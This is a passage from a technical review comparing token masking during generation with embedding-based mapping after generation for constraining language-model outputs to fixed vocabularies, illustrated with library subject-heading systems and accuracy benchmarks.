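Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. Forcing the models to begin with "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3 1.7B's score on GSM8K from 75.8% to 77.7%, but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on AIME from 62.2% to 55.6%.

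### Why a mask cannot lower the chance of the right answer

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask on the final answer does no harm under certain conditions. The proof has four steps:

1. Keep the prompt and the reasoning fixed, so that only the final answer can change.
2. Assume that the constraint allows the right answer. The mask then never removes any of its tokens.
3. At each step, the mask divides the probability of an allowed token by the feasible mass, the total probability of all the allowed tokens. This total is at most 1, so the token's probability rises or stays the same.
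4. Multiply the steps together. If *y* is the right answer, *p* its probability without the mask, *q* its probability with the mask and *Z* the feasible mass at each step, then

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \dots \times Z_T} \ge p(y)$$

When software draws tokens at random, the model's expected accuracy on a question is the probability of the right answer, so expected accuracy can't fall. It rises if the mask removes any probability at any step toward that answer.

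In the library example, *Kidney Calculi* had a probability of 0.24 without a mask. The feasible mass was 0.9 at the first token and 0.4 at the second, so the mask raised the probability to 0.24 / (0.9 × 0.4), or 0.67.

### When the assumptions fail

If the right answer isn't on the list, its probability falls to zero. The assumption can also fail because the proof treats the right answer as one particular sequence of tokens. The digit-by-digit mask on customs codes blocked the tokens Llama would normally have used to write the right code. A list of tools that offers "None" as the only way to decline has a similar problem.

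Constraining the output can reduce accuracy when the allowed words conflict with the prompt. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only these two words had almost no effect. When they kept the prompt but forbade both words and allowed ten others, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, although the new list contained suitable words for both opinions.

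The proof also doesn't cover masks that are on while the model reasons. Nguyen and colleagues accept that such a mask may remove good lines of reasoning along with bad ones. GPT-5.4 nano's collapse with XML therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, since that mask was on while the model should have been working out the answer.

### How this fits with distortion

The proof and the finding that masking distorts a model's choices seem to conflict because they use different baselines. Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with no mask, while Ye and colleagues compare it with the conditional distribution, which is the model's own probabilities for valid terms, rescaled once.

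Both results hold in the soccer example. The mask raised the probability of "used soccer shoes" from 0.324 to 0.36, so it did no harm by the first standard, but the conditional distribution would have raised it to 0.764. Masking never lowers the right answer's probability, but it can leave it far below the conditional probability, and a wrong answer such as "soccer gloves" can become more likely than the right one.

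The proof assumes that software draws tokens at random. But in every test except AIME, Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. Most of their experiments therefore test a case the proof doesn't cover.

Banerjee and colleagues note that a sound mask leaves an output unchanged if it was already valid. Under greedy decoding, each token in the model's unconstrained answer was the most probable one, and it remains so after masking if the list allows that answer. Masking can therefore turn wrong answers into right ones but not the reverse, as long as the same assumptions hold.

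A mask may not improve accuracy either. Greedy decoding produces "soccer shoes" without a mask and "soccer gloves" with one, and both count as wrong.

### Reason freely, constrain the final term

Whichever explanation is right, much the same remedy applies, which is to let the model reason without a mask and have the software constrain only the final term.

The simplest way to keep a required format from harming reasoning is to run the model twice, first to answer freely and then to put the answer into that format. Lee and colleagues found that this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11. The second run takes more time and roughly doubles the number of tokens.

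*Thinking Before Constraining* combines free reasoning and constrained output in one run, with a method called InWriting. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the mask then switches on for the answer. In the paper's tests, the method added 5 to 20 tokens. With a list of library headings, the model could discuss the article in ordinary words, and the mask would apply only when it names the heading.

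Accuracy depends on what triggers the mask. An early version also switched the mask on whenever the model wrote an opening brace. Models write braces in the middle of mathematical reasoning, so the mask often cut the reasoning short. Qwen3.5 9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K with this version, and 93.4% when only the token that ends the text could switch on the mask.

Many newer models already mark the end of their reasoning with a special token, and the mask can start after that token. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. A model that uses up its token limit while still reasoning never gives an answer. A model that skips the reasoning and answers directly never writes the end-of-reasoning token, so the mask never switches on. The paper solves the second problem by letting the model either open its reasoning or start a constrained answer at the first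 step.

Even when the switch works, the constrained answer may not match the reasoning. In one example from *Thinking Before Constraining*, the model reached $52,500 in its reasoning but wrote "52" in the answer field, possibly because the field didn't allow a comma. In another, it concluded that the answer was 0 but wrote 30. The reasoning was also wrong in both cases. Software could compare the reasoning's conclusion with the constrained answer and send any mismatch to a person.

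Free reasoning also helps less if the model doesn't know the list. Suppose a model reasons about what the customer wants and decides on "soccer shoes", which isn't on the list. Applying the mask then causes the same problem as before, and perhaps a worse one, because the reasoning has made the unavailable product even more probable. A short list can go into the prompt so that the model reasons about terms it is allowed to choose. For a long list, a search would have to supply the candidates.

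### Large models and long lists

Nguyen and colleagues used only models with at most 27 billion parameters to solve problems. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a schema takes up a larger share of a small model's capacity, which would mean that schemas harm large models less. Large models may also benefit less from constraints. The validity constraint added only 1 point for the 27-billion-parameter model on the puzzle with four names, though it added about 4 points with eight names.

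There is little independent evidence about large commercial models. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* promises valid output "without any impact to model performance". The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is consistent with this, since it scored 1.6 points higher on average with enforced JSON than in free text. But Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Lee and colleagues say four commercial models are too few for general conclusions. They also warn against applying their results to constraints that affect an answer's content and not just its format, and a closed vocabulary is one of those.

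Long lists are a bigger gap in the evidence. There are 456,976 strings of four lower-case letters, but the mask can describe them with a simple pattern, and a model that has written one letter can still choose any letter next. In a catalogue of products or diseases, the first word a model writes can rule out the right term. The closest test, with 49 diagnoses, had mixed results. Llama 3 8B scored 30.6% with free reasoning followed by a constrained answer, compared with 23.4% when Tam and colleagues asked it for JSON in the prompt. Gemma 2 9B scored 50.1% and 53.0% under the same two conditions.

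A better test would use thousands of irregular terms and give the same reasoning to three methods: no mask, step-by-step masking and a method that corrects the distortion. It would also include questions for which no listed term is right, since the proof doesn't apply to those.

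## Library subject headings: write freely, then map to the list

Libraries use much longer versions of the list of three kidney headings in the first example. A subject librarian works out what a book is about and gives it a few terms from an official list, so that readers can find all the books on a topic with one search. *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora* (2026) distinguishes this practice from derived indexing, which takes its terms from the text itself.

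German-speaking libraries share a list called the GND, whose 1.4 million entries include subjects, people, places and works. Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, give the example of a book on growth strategies for companies. Librarians assigned it the German terms for corporate growth, strategic management, competitiveness and growth strategy. Each term has an arbitrary number, such as 4078620-1 for corporate growth.

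The main list in the United States is the Library of Congress Subject Headings. Tang and Jiang (2025), in *Better Recommendations*, explain that a heading should cover at least a fifth of a book's content, and a book normally gets no more than three or four headings. Many headings also need subdivisions for place, period or type of work, each with its own rules. Checking these rules takes so long that many libraries have a backlog of books that readers can't yet find in the catalogue.

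In the German National Library's system, language models write keywords freely, and software then replaces each keyword with the closest term on a fixed list of subject headings. A mask could instead restrict the models to the list as they write.

### The five stages

The library entered its system in a 2025 competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025). The competition's records came from TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology, which adds around 15,000 titles a month and has 17 specialists to index them. Each team received titles and abstracts in German or English and had to suggest subjects from a part of the GND with about 200,000 terms.

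Kluge and Kähler (2025), in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, explain how the system works:

1. Seven open language models write keywords for the record. Each prompt contains 8 to 12 examples of other records with the librarians' terms, but not the list itself. The system uses 20 combinations of model and prompt.
2. Software finds the term on the list that is most similar to each keyword and stores the similarity.
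3. For each term, the software adds up the similarities from all the combinations and divides the total by 20.
4. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the record and rates the relevance of each term on a scale from 0 to 10.
5. The software calculates a final score, with a weight of 30% for the result of step 3 and 70% for the rating.

Step 2 relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

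$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_n b_n}{|a| \, |b|}$$

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "Kidney Stones" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the heading *Kidney Calculi* has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. With made-up embeddings for the other terms, the two invented headings from the first example get these similarities:

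| Keyword | *Kidney Calculi* | *Kidney Neoplasms* | *Heart Failure* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Stones | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| Kidney Failure | 0.80 | −0.28 | 0.60 |

The software correctly maps "Kidney Stones" to *Kidney Calculi*, but it also wrongly maps "Kidney Failure" to the same heading. A threshold that discards matches scoring below 0.9 keeps the first match and rejects the second.

If 12 of the 20 combinations produce "Kidney Stones", *Kidney Calculi* gets 12 × 0.96 / 20 = 0.576 in step 3. If its rating is 9 out of 10, its final score is 0.3 × 0.576 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.80. If two combinations produce a keyword that matches *Kidney Neoplasms* with a similarity of 0.9, and the rating is 2, that heading's final score is 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.17.

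The rating can also correct errors from step 2. The software embeds each keyword on its own, without the title or abstract, so the keyword "Mercury" gets the same embedding in a book about planets as in one about metals. The rating model receives the whole record, so it can give the wrong term a low score.

Using many models helped somewhat. On the library's own test records, the best F1 score was 0.42 with all 20 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.38 with only one. It also required a lot of computing. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, needed two graphics processors for more than 17 hours to write keywords for the competition's 27,987 test records.

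### Results against librarians' choices

To evaluate the suggestions, the organisers first compared them with the terms librarians had already assigned. TIB's specialists then judged the suggestions for 122 records directly.

| Team | Librarians' terms found in the first five suggestions | First five suggestions judged correct and relevant |
|---|---|---|
| German National Library | 47% | 53% |
| Annif | 49% | 46% |
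| DUTIR831 | 48% | 49% |
| RUC Team | 44% | 48% |

The German system came fourth in the official comparison with librarians' terms. That ranking averaged the results for lists of 5 to 50 suggestions, which put the system at a disadvantage because it gave only 18 on average. It came first when the specialists judged the suggestions, but on average they found more than two of its first five wrong or irrelevant.

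Some of the errors were valid terms at the wrong level of detail. In one case, the librarians had chosen the term for law, and the system suggested those for international law and European law. In 50 records that Kluge and Kähler checked by hand, the system had suggested 61% of the librarians' terms and close matches for another 14%.

D'Souza and colleagues also tried GPT-4o with a search engine for the list. It sometimes returned badly formed GND numbers, and it ranked below the competing teams. The German system can't return badly formed numbers because its models write only words and software supplies the numbers.

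*Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* (Caufield, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) divides the work the same way for biology and food. When the model extracts "garlic powder" from a recipe, an outside dictionary supplies the identifier FOODON:03301844. The software then checks that the identifier comes from an allowed vocabulary. The model therefore doesn't have to recall an arbitrary number, a task models do badly with medical codes.

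The German National Library later compared its system with XR-Transformer, a classifier that the library's researchers trained on 951,104 book titles. The classifier can suggest only terms that appeared in its training data, so it can't invent new ones.

| | Mapping system | XR-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Match with librarians' terms, titles only | 0.382 | 0.467 |
| Match with librarians' terms, longer texts | 0.364 | 0.398 |
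| Usefulness of the first five terms, titles only | 0.576 | 0.530 |
| Usefulness of the first five terms, longer texts | 0.601 | 0.512 |
| Time per title | 998 ms | 10.5 ms |

The classifier reproduced the librarians' choices better, but experts found the mapping system's suggestions more useful. The experts rated each term by how useful it would be in a search for the book, even if the cataloguing rules would not have produced it. The mapping system also did better with rare terms in longer texts. The experts rated each method on a different set of 500 to 600 books, so small differences in usefulness may not mean much. Kähler and colleagues consider the mapping system too slow to process large numbers of books every day.

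### Why correct country names became wrong subjects

The competition's list contained subjects but no country names. When a model correctly wrote the name of a country, the software matched it to the closest term on the list, which was an unrelated subject. Raising the similarity threshold did not fully solve the problem, since some unrelated terms were apparently similar enough to pass.

Kluge and Kähler got fewer wrong suggestions by matching against a longer list than the competition's. They added 109,382 names of people, places and organisations from the library's catalogue to about 200,000 subject terms, for a total of 309,417, so that a country name could match its own entry. The software then deleted every term that was not on the competition's list. The paper doesn't say how many wrong suggestions this prevented.

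The same method would help with the kidney headings. If the software matches against a longer list that includes *Kidney Failure*, the keyword "Kidney Failure" matches that entry exactly. The library doesn't allow that heading, so the software deletes it and suggests nothing. Without the extra entry, the keyword would become *Kidney Calculi* unless a threshold excluded it. The extra terms therefore let the software suggest nothing when the library doesn't use the correct term, but they can't help with a topic that is missing from both lists.

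### Library of Congress headings: more right ones and many wrong ones

In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis*, Liu, Thomale and colleagues (2025) tested mapping on 2,100 books with Llama 3.1 8B. The model suggested headings from each book's title and summary. If a suggestion was not among the Library of Congress's roughly 318,500 main headings, the software replaced it with the main heading with the closest embedding. Recall is the share of the cataloguers' headings that the system found, and precision is the share of its suggestions that the cataloguers had also chosen.

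| Method | Recall, before → after mapping | Precision, before → after mapping | Headings per book after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 14.7 |
| Three rounds of requests | 0.51 → 0.63 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 30.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.52 → 0.57 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 33.1 |
| One request, number of headings limited | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 3.2 |

Mapping raised recall with every method, so some of the invented headings must have been close to the right ones. It helped the fine-tuned model least, probably because that model had already learned to write many headings in their official form.

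Precision stayed very low. With three rounds of requests, the system gave about 30 headings per book and only one or two matched the cataloguers' choices, so a cataloguer would have to read through nearly 30 others to find them.

Limiting the number of suggestions worked much better. A small separate model predicted how many headings a book needed, and the prompt asked for that many. Precision rose to 0.26 after mapping, but about three quarters of the suggestions still differed from the cataloguers' choices. Some of these may have been suitable, since two cataloguers can reasonably choose different headings, but Liu and colleagues did not ask people to judge them.

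They describe no threshold for rejecting poor matches. A threshold might have removed some of the wrong headings, but not those the model wrote in valid form from the start.

### One invented keyword, five methods

Software can deal with an invented keyword in several ways. Suppose a model writes "Kidney Stones" for the article on kidney stones, and the library still allows only *Kidney Calculi*, *Kidney Neoplasms* and *Heart Failure*.

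An exact lookup compares the keyword with the list and finds no match, so the software can reject the keyword or pass it to a person. An exact lookup never replaces one term with another, so it can't introduce a new error, but here it loses a correct idea. Many vocabularies record synonyms, and an entry such as "Kidney Stones, see *Kidney Calculi*" would solve the problem without embeddings.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. It works well for spelling mistakes and word endings. "Kidney Calculus" is two edits from the heading *Kidney Calculi*. But "Kidney Stones" is seven edits from both *Kidney Calculi* and *Kidney Neoplasms*, so the two headings tie even though only the first is right. Terms with opposite meanings can also have similar spellings, as with hypertension (high blood pressure) and hypotension (low blood pressure),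 which are two edits apart.

In the made-up example, embedding similarity finds *Kidney Calculi* with a score of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the software accepts this match and rejects the one for "Kidney Failure". At 0.75 it accepts both, and at 0.97 it rejects both. No single threshold suits every embedding model and list, so a developer has to choose one by testing it on keywords with known answers, including some for which no term fits. As with the country names, a wrong match can score higher than expected.

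A second language model can make the final choice. The software gives it the article, the closest headings and the option "none of these". The model can use the article to choose between *Kidney Calculi* and *Kidney Neoplasms*, which isn't possible with only the embedding of a two-word keyword. The German system's rating step has a similar purpose. But the second model can choose only from the headings the search found. The tests on medical codes also showed that models seldom choose an empty answer.

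Poor search results can limit the accuracy of the whole method. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a test on European Union laws with 100 possible labels. Software compared the embedding of each document with those of the labels and kept the closest 32. These included only 31.2% of the correct labels, about as many as a random choice of 32 would have included, which limited every later model to an F1 score of about 0.47. The labels for laws may be unusually hard to match, but the result shows why developers should measure the search separately.

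The last option is to retry. If the software repeats the same request, it needs some randomness, because a program that always picks the most probable token will write "Kidney Stones" every time. If "Failure" always follows "Heart" in the toy example, a sampled answer is valid 42% of the time, so the software needs about 2.4 attempts on average. The accepted heading is *Kidney Calculi* in 57% of cases (0.24 / 0.42).

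This procedure, called rejection sampling, avoids the distortion that masking causes, but it could take a very large number of attempts when the list is long and the model has barely learned it.

### Retrying with the library's own lookup service

A retry works better if the prompt includes feedback on what was wrong. Tang and Jiang do this with a free online service from the Library of Congress. The model first suggests headings for a book. Software looks up each suggestion in the service, which returns matching official headings and related terms. The software adds these results to the prompt, and the model revises its suggestions. The cataloguer then receives the headings with links to their official entries.

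If the model invents a heading, the service might return the official heading for the same idea, which the model could then use. Because the software queries the library's current data, nobody has to maintain a separate copy of the list. But a person or a model still has to decide whether each heading suits the book.

Tang and Jiang built three versions: an add-on for ChatGPT, a browser extension that uses Gemini, and a tool that other models such as Claude can call. The ChatGPT version also calculates how similar each suggestion is to the headings found. Cataloguers who tried the first two responded enthusiastically, but the paper includes no accuracy measurements, so it's unclear how often the second attempt improves on the first.

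### Inventing a category on purpose

A 2026 proposal for online shops deliberately uses invented terms. A furniture shop has hundreds of categories and wants to find the right one for the search "brown coffee table". The prompt gives a small, cheap model a few real categories as examples, not the full list, and asks it to invent a new one that would suit the search.

The model might write "Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee", a category that doesn't exist. Software uses it only as a search query, calculating its embedding and finding the closest real category, "Furniture / Living Room Furniture / Coffee Tables & End Tables / Coffee Tables".

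Searching with the invented category can work better than searching with the customer's words because the category has the same form as the real ones and adds context, such as the living room. This approach also avoids limits on schema length. The proposal includes a worked example but no accuracy test.

The library benchmark provides some indirect support for having a language model write keywords first. The system that did this had an F1 score of 0.382, compared with 0.285 when software used embeddings to match book titles directly to the GND. But the higher-scoring system also used a language model to rate the results, so the keywords may not account for the whole difference.

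### Mapping compared with masking

| | Mapping after generation | Masking during generation |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | Only the finished text | Control over how the software picks tokens, or a provider's schema feature |
| When the list changes | Calculate embeddings for the new terms | Rebuild the prefix tree or automaton |
| When the model would write a synonym | Can find the official term by its meaning | Blocks the synonym and continues from what the model has already written |
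| When no term fits | Can reject a poor match | Has to pick a term unless the list has a "none of these" entry |

Mapping works with any chat service, including those that limit the number of enum values. If the software is well designed, the list is easy to change with either mapping or constrained decoding. Mapping needs one new embedding for each new term, and the fastest constrained decoding system for tool names rebuilds its mask in a few hundredths of a second. Changing the embedding model takes more work because the software has to recalculate every embedding.

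The clearest advantage of mapping is that it handles synonyms. Suppose the library adds *Myocardial Infarction*, the medical name for a heart attack. A model without a mask writes "Heart Attack" for an article about one, and a good embedding model can match this to *Myocardial Infarction*. With a mask, once the model has written "Heart", it can only continue with "Failure", so the article gets the wrong heading even though the right one was on the list.

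A mask has an advantage over simple mapping when the meaning of a term depends on the article, because the model has the whole article while it chooses between valid terms. Simple mapping compares only the finished keyword with the list. A rating step reduces this disadvantage but requires more computation.

No published study appears to have compared embedding-based mapping with masking on the same task. In one of the two closest studies, Cook and Song searched free answers for the allowed labels, starting with the longest so that "very positive" would not count as "positive". This was about as accurate as masking, but the models nearly always wrote a listed label, so mapping would have had almost nothing to correct.

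Xu and Bouyarmane gave models the same prompts with and without a mask, and the highest accuracy came with the mask in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. However, they counted every invalid answer as wrong instead of mapping it to the closest category. On questions from bank customers, Qwen3-8B reasoned first and then, without a mask, gave a valid category 69.2% of the time and the right one 37.6% of the time. With the mask, it was right 61.0% of the time. If the invalid answers had been mapped to categories, accuracy without the mask could have been anywhere from 37.6% to 68.4%, depending on how many were matched correctly. Because 61.0% falls within that range, the experiment can't show whether masking or mapping is better.

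Mapping and masking can both silently replace an invented term with a valid but wrong one. With mapping, the software can keep the original keyword and the similarity score, so a cataloguer who sees that "Kidney Failure" became *Kidney Calculi* can spot the error without opening the article. With a mask, the model never writes "Kidney Failure", so the cataloguer has no original keyword to check, although the software can record how much probability the mask removed.

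A library can keep a keyword that matches nothing on the list. Tang and Jiang mention a proposal to store such keywords in a part of the catalogue record that accepts uncontrolled terms. Readers could then find the article by searching for "Kidney Failure", while the official headings would contain only terms from the list.
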